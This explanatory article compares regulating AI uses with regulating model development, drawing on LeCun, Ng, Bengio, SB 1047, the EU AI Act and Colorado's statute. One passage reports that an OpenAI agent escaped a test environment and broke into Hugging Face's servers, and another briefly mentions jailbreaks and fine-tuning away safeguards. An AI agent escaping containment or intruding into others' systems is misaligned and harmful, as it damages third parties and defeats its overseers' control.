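# Regulating AI applications rather than model development, and the view of AI as a tool behind it

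## From research to use: the points at which law can act

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) differ in what lawyers call the trigger, the fact that brings someone under a duty. A use-based rule applies when an organisation uses AI for a particular purpose, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. A developer duty applies to a company because it trains or releases a powerful model, whatever its customers later do with it.

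For years regulators hardly had to choose between regulating the development of AI and regulating its use. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, call the older kind of AI task-specific. A company might train a system on records of past loans so that banks can predict which borrowers will repay. Everyone involved knows what the system is for, and a rule on lending reaches all of them. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Developers train language models largely by making them fill in missing words across an enormous body of text, and the models learn from this to translate, write code or summarise a contract. Nobody has to decide during training what the model will be used for.

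A developer is the organisation that trains a model. An application is a product or service that uses the model for a particular purpose, and a deployer is the organisation or person who puts a model or an application to use. Sources use these terms differently. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, uses "provider" for whoever develops a model or a system and markets it under its own name, so a firm that builds an application can also be a provider. The Act's definition of "deployer", which *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reproduces, excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" only for the intermediate firm that adapts a model, and "user" for the organisation at the end of the supply chain.

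### One model, six points

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory trains a language model, a software firm uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants, a supermarket chain buys the tool, and a woman who applied for a job on the tills is rejected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the technical side of this process into stages, from data collection to monitoring after release. When deciding where to place a legal duty, it helps to add research as the first stage and to separate a company's internal use of a model from its release.

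Research comes first. University scientists and company researchers look for better methods and often publish what they find. They can test whether a method works in experiments, but they can rarely know what it will be good for. The computer scientist Yann LeCun worked on convolutional networks, a method of image recognition, at AT&T Bell Labs from 1988. The method later came to dominate driving assistance and medical image analysis, as LeCun recounted in *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023). Researchers can still change the direction of their work and decide whether to publish it. The law has little to regulate at this stage because there is no product and no customer. It can attach conditions to funding. It can also require an ethics board to review work that might bring rapid advances in capability, as Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, proposed to the US Senate in *Written Testimony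 of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023).

Training turns methods into a model and costs far more than research. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The laboratory gathers and filters data, then runs weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, sometimes on another company's machines. Its staff then refine the model by training it on chosen examples and rewarding good outputs. The laboratory knows what data and how much computation it used, but it cannot predict exactly what the model will be able to do, since new abilities sometimes appear unexpectedly. It can still change nearly everything at this stage, and may remove texts that contain dangerous knowledge, train a smaller model or not start at all. A regulator can check the amount of computation fairly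 easily, which makes it a tempting trigger for regulation. Wang and colleagues accept that advantage but consider computation a poor guide to the harm a particular application might do.

Once the model exists, the laboratory tests it and may use it in-house, for instance to write software, possibly without anyone outside knowing. The tests help, but they do not reliably predict how useful or risky the model will be after release. In the supermarket example, the laboratory does not know that anyone will use its model to rank applicants, so it has no reason to test for that. At this stage it can still retrain the model, add safeguards, restrict access to a few staff or shelve the model without affecting any customers.

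Harm can still begin at this point. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software or other tools. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). A duty that starts only when a model goes on sale would have started too late. But outsiders can see especially little of the systems that companies use only internally.

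A developer can release a model in two ways. It can keep the model on its own servers, where customers send requests and receive answers. The developer can then watch for misuse, block some requests, close accounts, and update or withdraw the model after release. Alternatively, it can publish open weights, meaning the trained parameters themselves, which anyone can download, run on their own machines and alter. This gives researchers and small firms a model they could never have afforded to train. But nobody can recall the weights, users can remove the safeguards more easily, and the model can run where no one is monitoring it. Release is therefore the developer's last chance to change that version of an open-weight model.

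The software firm now builds its application. A model and a product are separate things, even when one company makes both. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and access to the web. The firm builds a similar system on a smaller scale. It may fine-tune the model by training it a little further on past job applications, and connect it to the supermarket's personnel records. Unlike the laboratory, the firm knows what the tool will be used for, so it can properly test whether the tool ranks women below equally qualified men.

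The firm also decides what the tool may do. A person still chooses if the tool only produces a list, but if it can also write to applicants, arrange interviews and send rejections without approval, the firm has built an agent. Reed and colleagues distinguish an agent's goal, which the human user sets, from the means, which the system works out and which can be unexpected. The firm lacks knowledge of the model's weaknesses and depends heavily on the laboratory for it. Wang and colleagues explain that under the AI Act, a deployer like this firm can become a provider, with a provider's duties, if it substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose.

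The last stage is use, where the supermarket is the deployer. Its staff know the job, the applicants and how much attention anyone pays to the ranking. They can check a sample of the rejections, overrule the tool or stop using it, but they cannot repair the model and may never have heard of the laboratory that trained it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points to evidence that software suppliers have sometimes shifted the management of risk onto end users, which works badly when those users lack practical control. Reed and colleagues would call the applicant, who took no part in any of this, the recipient. She experiences the outcome and knows only that she did not get the job.

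Parties further along the chain therefore know less about the model and more about its use, and no single party knows everything about both. Reed and colleagues give several reasons why warnings are not passed on. Firms keep what they know confidential, and some do not realise that they have created a risk. Other risks arise only when components from different suppliers are combined, so nobody could have reported them earlier. Real chains are also less tidy than the supermarket's. One company can train a model, build the application and use it, and a developer that updates a released model is back at the training stage while its customers continue to use it.

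### Rules before harm and liability after it

At each of these points, law can act before harm occurs or after it. Rules that apply before harm forbid certain actions or require others, such as obtaining a licence, running a test or filing a safety analysis. An authority can enforce them against a company whose product has never hurt anyone. Under liability, someone who has been harmed goes to court, and the court decides who pays. The prospect of paying also prevents some harm by making companies more careful, but only if they expect victims to find out what happened, prove it and collect compensation.

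The rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved, because the letter does not mention it. If she does find out, the obvious course is to sue the supermarket for discrimination. A claim against the laboratory is much harder, because liability for a machine's failure generally depends on what its maker could foresee and what precautions it took. The laboratory can answer that it did not foresee its model being used to fill supermarket jobs. Wang and colleagues compare model developers to telephone makers, whom courts do not hold liable for crimes planned by phone. They add that once another firm has fine-tuned a model, a court can no longer cleanly separate the original component from the later changes, which makes a case longer and more expensive.

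Strict liability makes it easier for victims to claim compensation, because they do not have to show that anyone was careless. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the manufacturers of defective software and components. Victims must still show that there was a defect and that it caused the damage.

Rules that apply before any harm occurs have their own drawbacks. Someone has to describe the danger in advance, and the paperwork also falls on projects that would never have hurt anyone. The case for such rules is strongest where the damage would be irreversible or too large for any company to pay for, because a court judgment afterwards would repair very little of it.

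The choice between use-based rules and developer duties is separate from the choice between before and after, so four combinations are possible. In the supermarket's case they might look like this:

| | Before harm | After harm |
|---|---|---|
| Use-based rule | The software firm must test its ranking tool for discrimination before selling it. | The applicant can sue the supermarket for discrimination in hiring. |
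| Developer duty | The laboratory must show a regulator its safety analysis before releasing the model. | The laboratory pays if a defect in its model causes damage. |

Some measures belong in more than one column. Compulsory insurance requires a company to buy cover before anything goes wrong and pays out afterwards. Lawsuits can also seek to change a company's future conduct. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on general state law on unfair competition and public nuisance, and the state wants the court to order changes in how the company works.

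### LeCun and Bengio

LeCun, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's general-purpose models. LeCun and Bengio now hold opposite views on regulation. LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has founded a company called AMI Labs. Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build trustworthy AI, according to AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

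LeCun holds that law should govern how people use AI, but not research or the release of models. He regards AI systems as tools that competent makers can keep within limits. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he blamed the recent incidents on poor human oversight and system design.

Bengio argues that general-purpose capability is itself hazardous because the same model can serve good and seriously harmful ends, so developers must have duties before deployment. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), he called for developers to prove a system's safety to outside experts before training it and again before deploying it.

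### The questions in order

Anyone choosing one of these positions, or a compromise between them, has to answer six questions. The order matters because there is no point in drafting a duty before knowing its purpose.

1. What does the proposed rule cover? "Leave research and release alone" could protect a doctoral student's paper, or a company's launch of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Those are very different exemptions.
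2. What does a law on uses catch, and what gets past it?
3. Is the model a controllable tool? On the tool view, a model has no aims of its own, its makers can keep it within limits, and it does what its user directs. The more of that is true, the more a legislator can safely leave to rules on users.
4. Is the capability itself a hazard? A technology is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends with little or no change. Plenty of ordinary things fit that description, so the label alone does not justify a duty on the developer.
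5. Who can actually reduce the risk? The answer may differ between a hosted model and one with open weights, and between a biased ranking tool and an agent that breaks into a server.
6. How should the duty read? Its wording has to fix who owes it, what triggers it and when it begins, without catching research that it was never meant to touch.

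## What LeCun's rule covers and the reasons given for it

### How far up the chain the rule reaches

LeCun stated his rule most briefly in June 2021, when he was chief AI scientist at Facebook (now Meta). He told the news agency AFP that he generally favoured regulating "a particular application rather than a technology" (Barthelemy, 2021, *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech*).

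The example was face recognition. A week earlier, the European Union's data protection agencies had called for a ban on using AI to identify people in public places. LeCun wanted regulators to separate good uses from bad ones. He said the technology could help people open a bank account or claim social services in countries where they cannot easily prove who they are. But he also wanted "very strict regulations" against identifying people's faces as they pass through public spaces. A use-based rule can therefore be severe, and might ban software on the street that it allows in a bank. In 2021 LeCun wanted the law to leave research alone, and he warned that Europe could fall behind if its rules were too restrictive.

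In September 2023 LeCun testified to the US Senate on Meta's behalf and distinguished less sharply between regulating applications and regulating model development. He welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements and on standards for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. He did not say whether such standards should be binding, and he praised the voluntary commitments that companies had made to the White House. But a model's developer is best able to red-team it before release, so these standards would extend to model development, which his slogan leaves out. He also told the senators that not every model can or should be open-sourced. Because a company's witness has reasons to sound cooperative, the testimony is better evidence of what Meta was ready to accept than of LeCun's own view.

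A month later he told the *Financial Times*, more bluntly, that regulating research and development in AI was "incredibly counterproductive", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. The addition of "development" is important because in an AI company it includes training, so this wording exempts a laboratory building a frontier model as well as a doctoral student writing a paper. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* describes a social media post from the same year in which he favoured regulating products and opposed regulating research and development. He also warned against regulating open-source AI, which extends the exemption to releasing models.

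In 2024, LeCun applied the rule to California's SB 1047. For models costing more than $100 million to train, the bill would have required developers to test for severe risks and put reasonable safeguards in place. In a July post reproduced by Fortune (2024), LeCun wrote that it would "essentially kill open source AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. At the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology* session in early 2025, LeCun again complained about rules that in effect make it illegal to distribute open-source AI. By "open source" he mostly means open weights, and he acknowledged at the session that the two technically differ.

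LeCun gave his clearest account of how the rule should work in July 2025, in a conversation transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). The interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, remarked that governments regulate aviation heavily and AI hardly at all. LeCun disagreed, saying that a company that wants to deploy AI for medical image analysis or driving assistance already has to test it carefully and get a government agency's authorisation. He said chatbots need no authorisation because the risk of major harm from them is small. This exemption rests on an estimate of risk rather than on the distinction between applications and technology, since a chatbot is an application. If the estimate rose, LeCun's reasoning would allow an approval process for chatbots as well.

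In 2026 LeCun kept the rule but allowed some exceptions. In a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he granted that the threshold for publishing research could be raised for reasons of safety or geopolitics, but said that secrecy slows down whoever practises it (LeCun and Manyika 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). When the United States blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models in June, he likened this to banning the printing press and took the position "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no" (Kitson 2026, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*). In Seoul in October he opposed calls to slow AI development, but said that safe development depends on appropriate safety standards (박 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

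On a strict reading, the rule exempts research, training and release from regulation. On a milder reading, which allows for LeCun's concessions, the law could set standards for testing and disclosure, and developers would keep some models unpublished. He told the senators that governments, especially democracies, should work together to set common standards, but he did not say which models should stay unpublished. Much of what Bengio asks for is incompatible with the strict reading, though some of it might fit the milder one.

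### Ng's distinction between technology and applications

Andrew Ng, who founded the research group Google Brain, draws the same distinction in more detail. In Ng (2023), *Keep Open Source Free!*, he refers to general-purpose models as foundation models and classes them as technology. Applications are products that use such a model, such as a website that offers a chat service or a medical device that interacts with patients. He wants good regulation of applications, and he approves of the EU AI Act's attention to software for sorting job applications. Under this approach, the law in the supermarket case would cover the ranking tool but not the laboratory.

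In response to California's bill, Ng added an analogy in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024). An electric motor is a technology, and it becomes an application when someone puts it in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, he argues, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful, and blenders and dialysis machines would disappear along with the bombs. An inspector also cannot tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. Ng concludes that safety is a property of applications, a point he credits to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

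This reasoning is convincing for the medical device. Its maker knows who the patients are and which mistakes are dangerous, and can count those mistakes in a trial. Nobody could run that trial on the model alone, because nobody would know which patients or mistakes to look for. The chat service is a harder case. Ng defines an application as something designed to meet particular customer needs, but people ask a chatbot about their taxes, a rash or the weaknesses of a computer network. Showing that the service is safe would require testing nearly everything the model can do, which is hardly different from testing the model itself.

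Ng also concedes that nobody knows how to build a model that people cannot adapt to harmful uses. Fine-tuning can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and users get round the safeguards of closed models with cleverly worded requests, known as jailbreaking. Ng infers that it is unfair to hold developers liable for something they cannot prevent. His opponents could equally infer that the decision to release a model deserves more scrutiny, because no later safeguard is reliable.

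Much depends on what the developer is liable for. Ng's motor manufacturer pays for any harmful use, however careful it was. SB 1047 was narrower in the version defended by Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in their *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, which Bengio also signed. A developer would have been financially responsible only if four conditions held together:

- The model caused or materially enabled mass casualties or $500 million in damage, for example through a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.
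- Its training had cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 computing operations, which no existing model had then reached.
- A search engine, a weaker model or public information could not have served the same purpose.
- The developer had failed to take reasonable care.

The analogy is a good objection to strict liability for every misuse, but a much weaker objection to a duty of care, which a motor manufacturer could meet and stay in business.

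### The argument in five premises

LeCun has never set out his case as a formal argument, but his statements and Ng's fit together as follows.

1. Harm arises when someone uses a model. Training or publishing one does not hurt anybody.
2. The user, or the company that makes the product, decides what the use will be.
3. The model adds no aims of its own. It does what people direct it to do, within limits that its makers can set.
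4. The law on products and on conduct, extended where necessary, can reach those users and product makers.
5. Duties further up the chain burden good uses along with bad ones, because a developer cannot tell them apart during training.

Therefore the law should regulate uses and leave research, training and release alone.

Premise 3 is the tool view, and the first two premises depend on it. People fully decide how a model is used only if it does what they direct, and a model that gets past the limits its makers set could do damage during a test, before anyone has put it to use. Premises 4 and 5 are about courts, regulators and costs, so whether they are true doesn't depend on what models are like.

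LeCun is surer about the model's lack of aims than about the limits. He said in the World Economic Forum session that language models have no intentions, and he told Forlini that the agents in the 2026 incidents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do". But in the same World Economic Forum session he also called large language models "intrinsically unsafe", because their makers have no direct way to control the models' output. He did not think this was particularly dangerous, because the models were not very smart. He expects a future design to solve the problem by pursuing explicit objectives within built-in guardrails, though he told Thompson that specifying those guardrails is "not a solved problem". He was therefore relying more on the weakness of early 2025 models than on their makers' control. Anyone who thinks models have become much more capable since then needs another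 reason to accept premise 3.

The argument can fail even if the tool view is true. Russell and colleagues ask what the "application" is when someone who ignores the law causes a catastrophe with a model. Such a person has no product to certify or licence to lose, and the model may obey them perfectly, which makes things worse. A startup founder similarly argued in the Los Angeles Times (2024) that cyberattacks and the use of bioweapons are already illegal, so a law against harmful uses adds little, and a way to prevent the harm is still missing. Both objections challenge premise 4, most strongly where punishment deters nobody. They don't undermine it for the supermarket, which regulators can find and which has a reputation to protect and lawyers to advise it.

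Premise 5 is true of almost any preventive rule, but the conclusion requires that the burden outweigh the harm prevented. Ng argues that beneficial uses of AI vastly outnumber harmful ones. That comparison ignores how much good or harm each use does, and the harm from one bomb can outweigh the benefits of a thousand blenders.

### Regulatory capture

LeCun also has reasons for his rule that do not depend on seeing AI as a tool. One is regulatory capture, which happens when companies bend regulation to serve their own interests. In his 2023 post he accused the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind of lobbying, under the guise of safety, for rules that would favour their own firms. He attributed such calls for regulation to a "superiority complex" among companies that trust only themselves to develop AI safely, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's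 AI optimism is overblown*. For example, a safety assessment may cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, but the large one can afford it and has lobbyists to influence what the assessment must contain.

The argument about regulatory capture does not depend on what models are like. If models turned out to have aims of their own, capture would matter more, because the captured regulator would be failing at a more important job.

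The main reply is that a law can exempt small companies. Bengio defended SB 1047 in Fortune (2024) by arguing that it covered only models costing over $100 million to train and so would not hamper startups. The large companies also did not behave as the capture theory predicts. None of the major AI companies supported the bill as it stood in August 2024 (Lovely, 2024, *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*). Google and Meta opposed it, OpenAI spoke out against it, and Anthropic asked for extensive changes. Their resistance does not rule out capture, because a company can fight a state bill and hope to shape a milder federal one. OpenAI did argue that serious risks were a matter for the federal government.

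Bengio also wrote that companies should not be allowed to grade their own homework. Yet he described the bill as relying on developers to assess their own risks, which would have left them plenty of influence over the result. The danger of regulatory capture is a good reason to exempt small firms and have outsiders check the large ones. It is a weaker reason to regulate uses instead of development, because getting a medical device approved also costs money, which favours richer companies.

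### Concentration of control

LeCun thinks the biggest danger of AI, at least in the short term, is that a few companies will control what people see and read. He told Thompson that people will soon do everything online through AI assistants. If all the assistants come from a handful of firms on the American west coast or in China, everyone else will have to live with those firms' cultural assumptions and political biases. He wants a wide choice of assistants for the same reason that a democracy needs a varied press. He thinks only open models can provide that choice, because many different groups can adapt them.

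The American ban of June 2026 makes the worry more concrete. A government can cut foreigners off from a model that runs on a company's servers, but it cannot take back weights they have already downloaded.

This reason still applies if the tool view is false, because wide distribution would still prevent a monopoly. But wide distribution would also give many more people systems that nobody fully controls, and a legislator would have to weigh that danger against the danger of a monopoly.

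During the fight over SB 1047, LeCun warned that without open-source AI, "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die." Supporters replied that the bill covered only the most expensive models. Lovely reports that the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, also amended it to make clear that the requirement to be able to shut a model down did not apply to open-source models. That does not remove the worry entirely, because a startup that spends very little on training may still depend on a model that cost $100 million. If the developer doesn't publish the next version, the startup suffers even though the law doesn't cover it.

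Openness may not spread control as widely as LeCun hopes. He expects one or two open models to dominate, much as Linux does on servers, and whoever trains those models will influence everything that others build on them. The Decoder suggested that Meta might want its models to become what Android is for Google, a free platform from which the owner earns money in other ways. LeCun proposes an international partnership in which each region would contribute computing power and train on its own data without handing the data over. That would answer the objection, but it has yet to produce the dominant model he has in mind.

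### Open research

LeCun told Manyika that publication keeps scientists from fooling themselves, since other people can check the work and find mistakes. He also credits the speed of progress in AI to the sharing of papers and code. He said in the Digital Watch transcript that Meta's research laboratory alone had released around 1,000 projects in 11 years. Sharing also helps safety research, because outsiders can hardly assess a system they cannot run and modify. He thinks secrecy would not keep ideas from rival countries for long and would slow down the country that practised it. The Chinese company DeepSeek learned from Meta's Llama models, and Meta's researchers then learned from DeepSeek.

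If models are harder to control than LeCun thinks, independent scrutiny becomes more valuable, but it no longer follows that everyone should have the weights. A developer can let selected researchers examine a model closely without publishing it, although letting the developer choose its own critics is a serious weakness.

Russell and colleagues are academics, and many of them work with open models every day. They reply that researchers in other fields sometimes conclude that a piece of work poses more risks than benefits, and that the same may become true of some AI models. Under SB 1047, companies would still have decided whether to release a model, but they would have been held responsible for severe harm if they had been careless. A commentator for LawAI, a legal research institute, concedes more to LeCun. The commentator accepts that rules on frontier models may substantially inhibit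 open-source development, but argues that the risk of releasing dangerous capabilities justifies them.

Vague rules discourage companies from giving models away more than clear rules would, because a company that earns little directly from a free model has little reason to take a legal risk it cannot estimate. Fortune (2024) reported in July that, according to critics of SB 1047, developers feared liability for whatever customers did with their models.

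LeCun's optimism about openness also comes from his view of people. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he says he thinks people are fundamentally good and that many who fear AI disaster do not think so. He may well be right about most people, but the letter's argument is about a single malicious actor, whom other people's good intentions do not stop. Since LeCun now accepts that safety could be a reason to publish less, the remaining disagreement is over which models are dangerous enough to hold back and whether the developer alone should decide.

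### Ignorance of future designs

LeCun also argues that it is too early to regulate model development. He told the *Financial Times* that regulating AI now was like regulating aviation before modern aircraft existed. In his view, large language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they do not plan or understand the physical world. In early 2025 he predicted that better designs would replace them at the centre of AI systems within three to five years. A law written for language models would then be designed for outdated systems.

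If the tool view is false, we know even less about how future systems will behave, but that ignorance is no longer a reason to wait. Waiting makes sense for LeCun because he expects the next designs to be safe by construction. Someone who doubts this would be leaving development unregulated until 2028 or 2030, by LeCun's timetable, in the hope that he is right.

The main reply is that a law can impose a duty without prescribing a design. SB 1047 would have required reasonable care but left the method open, so the standard of care could change with the technology. Russell and colleagues also reject the idea that regulation must wait for the science to mature. They point out that developers had already promised at a summit in Seoul to test for severe risks and, in extreme cases, not to deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below a set threshold.

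LeCun's objection is stronger against fixed numbers. A threshold of 10^26 operations was chosen with large language models in mind, and a different kind of system might be dangerous well below it or harmless far above it. But a list of regulated uses can also go out of date, because legislators cannot include uses that nobody has thought of yet.

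## Writing a rule on uses and seeing what it catches

To turn LeCun's rule into a statute, a legislator has to name the uses, grade their risk, decide which organisation is responsible for each, set that organisation's duties and choose an enforcer. The European Union and Colorado have both done this, and each has already had to redo parts of it.

### Naming the uses and grading them

The EU AI Act is the fullest example of a rule on uses. Most of the Act concerns what people use AI systems for, though one chapter puts duties on the makers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sets out four levels of risk.

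The Act bans nine practices at the highest risk level, including social scoring, predicting whether a particular person will commit a crime, recognising emotions in workplaces and schools, and live face recognition by police in public places, with some exceptions. High-risk uses are legal under conditions. The Commission's examples include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan, and safety components in transport and in robot-assisted surgery. Uses at the next level down require only disclosure, such as telling people that they are chatting with a machine. The Act sets no rules for the remaining uses.

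The same face-matching software can therefore be placed at different levels depending on its use. Police are normally barred from running it live on a crowd, while much lighter rules apply to a bank that compares a new customer's face with her passport photo. This is close to what LeCun asked for in 2021.

AI can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline explains, is through product safety law and covers AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product. The second is Annex III of the Act, which lists eight areas, such as employment and education. The product route is easier to inspect because inspectors who know the product already exist, whereas nobody inspected CV-sorting software before the Act.

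A few words in a definition can greatly change how many tools a law covers. California and Colorado will both start applying rules on automated decisions on 1 January 2027, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares them in *A view from DC*. California's rules cover a tool only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, while Colorado's require only that the tool's output guide or assist a decision and have more than a trivial effect on the result.

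Suppose a supermarket manager understands the ranking, also reads the CVs, and has the authority to disagree with the tool. California's rules would not apply to her employer, but Colorado's would. Colorado's wording suits a ranking tool better, since a manager with 400 applications may never look at the bottom half of the list. But California's wording gives employers a reason to train reviewers properly, because a reviewer who only clicks "approve" does not count as human involvement.

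### Saying who owes what, and to whom

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers "consequential decisions" about people in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. If the supermarket chain from the earlier example operates in Colorado, most of the statute's duties will apply to it.

Before using the ranking tool, the chain must tell applicants about it, which it can do with a prominent notice near the application form. If it rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to explain the decision in plain language, including the part the tool played. The applicant can then ask for the tool's name, its maker and the kinds of personal data it used, and can correct factual errors. She can also ask for a review by a trained person with the power to overrule the decision, though the chain has to provide one only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

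The software firm, which the statute confusingly calls a "developer", owes the supermarket information about the tool's intended uses, its training data, its known limitations and risks, and how to monitor it. The statute follows LeCun's boundary in that the laboratory that trained the underlying model usually owes nothing, and a company that makes a component is exempt if another firm builds it into a hiring tool without its knowledge.

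Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and he must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before acting. The applicant cannot sue over a missing notice, but she can still sue for discrimination under older law. The court then divides the fault between the supermarket and the software firm. Neither company can use a contract to pass the cost of its own discrimination to the other.

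The duty to disclose "known" limitations is weaker than it looks, because a firm that never tests its tool for bias has very little to disclose. The threat of a discrimination suit gives the firm a reason to test, but a cautious lawyer might advise against having bad results on file. Enforcement also looks weak. For the first year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra employee to implement the whole act.

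The EU asks more of the company that makes the product. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data and design it so that people can oversee it. The 2026 amendments left these duties unchanged, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. This makes the software firm responsible for the testing, since it knows both the tool and the purpose.

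### Where the laws stand in December 2026

Much of this law does not apply yet, and some of it never will.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU: the first eight bans | In force since February 2025 |
| EU: disclosure that people are dealing with AI | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| EU: ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
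| EU: listed high-risk uses, including hiring | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| EU: high-risk AI inside regulated products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| Colorado: the 2024 AI act | Replaced without ever being implemented |
| Colorado: Senate Bill 26-189 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Texas: House Bill 1709 | Never enacted |

The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the Act. Without a standard, it has to work out for itself, for example, what counts as adequate human oversight of a CV sorter. According to the Parliament's timeline, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in preparation.

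The EU Council gave the amendments its final approval in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls them more cosmetic than real. In her view, the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the EU has only given itself more time. A rejected applicant could also object to the delay, but because it postpones requirements that might protect them.

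Colorado changed the substance of its 2024 AI act. Businesses had criticised the act for its broad risk-management duties and its impact assessments, which are written studies of the harm a system might do, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the company xAI challenged the act in court in April 2026 and that enforcement was on hold afterwards. In May the governor signed a replacement that relies on disclosure and on the rights of the people affected.

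The arguments have continued over the detailed rules, which were still in draft in late October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that companies would see the final rules only shortly before they had to comply. The attorney general's department had said that he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, but Crenshaw wanted a binding delay of at least 12 months because such a statement does not bind anyone later. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations asked for stronger rules in the same consultation.

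### One model, three uses

Suppose the laboratory's model is now used in three places. The supermarket's ranking tool runs on it. A manufacturer has built it into a product that marks possible tumours on scans for a doctor to check. The laboratory also offers it to the public as a chatbot, and a stranger is asking it about chemistry.

Both laws hold someone responsible for the ranking tool. In Colorado, the supermarket will have to provide information and explanations from January, and in the EU, the software firm will have to manage the tool's risks from December 2027.

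The scan reader's maker and user are both regulated too. In the EU, the manufacturer must already comply with medical device law, and the AI Act's high-risk duties follow by the product route in 2028, with the hospital as the deployer. Colorado's statute largely exempts devices that the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees, and the hospital owes patients only a general notice that it uses such technology. Patients lose little from this exemption, because the FDA is much better placed than a state attorney general to judge a diagnostic device.

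If the doctor ignores the approved product and pastes a scan into the public chatbot, that changes the system's purpose, and the hospital could become a provider under the AI Act. It would then owe a full set of design duties for a model it did not build and cannot inspect. This gives the hospital a strong reason to forbid the shortcut, which may be the best outcome. In Colorado, the exemption covers most health-care providers whatever tool they use, so the new statute adds only the general notice, though the law on medical negligence still applies.

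The stranger is using the model without a regulated deployer, and he is not a deployer himself under the AI Act because he is acting privately. Answering chemistry questions is not on the high-risk list, so the use-based part of the Act only requires the laboratory to make clear that he is talking to a machine. Colorado's statute does not apply, since nobody is making a decision about a person. If he has downloaded open weights and runs the model at home, there is no chat service to regulate.

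| | Ranking applicants | Reading scans | Answering a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product maker | Software firm | Device manufacturer | The laboratory itself |
| Regulated deployer | Supermarket | Hospital | None |
| EU duties | High-risk duties from December 2027 | Device law now, high-risk duties from August 2028 | Disclosure that it is AI |
| Colorado's 2026 statute | Notice, explanation, human review | Mostly exempt, general notice to patients | Does not apply |

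Nearly everyone who asks a chatbot about chemistry has an ordinary reason, such as homework or a stained carpet, so the column should be empty for most of them. The empty column is a problem only in the rare case of someone who wants to make a weapon. Criminal law applies to that person, but it may be enforced too late to prevent harm. A legislature could name the chat service as a regulated use, and Colorado has passed a separate act on chatbots. But a rule meant to stop the service from helping such a person would in practice require testing the model, as with Ng's chat service.

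### The scholarly case for regulating uses

Wang and colleagues give the best argument for accepting that gap in most cases. Tools that screen job applicants, borrowers and tenants all help someone make decisions about people, so they raise the same worries about fairness and explanation. A legislature can write one set of rules for all of them, as Colorado did. General-purpose models aren't tied to one kind of use. The same model may write a children's story that is unsuitable for a six-year-old, invent cases or leak a client's secrets when drafting legal documents, and leave security holes when writing software.

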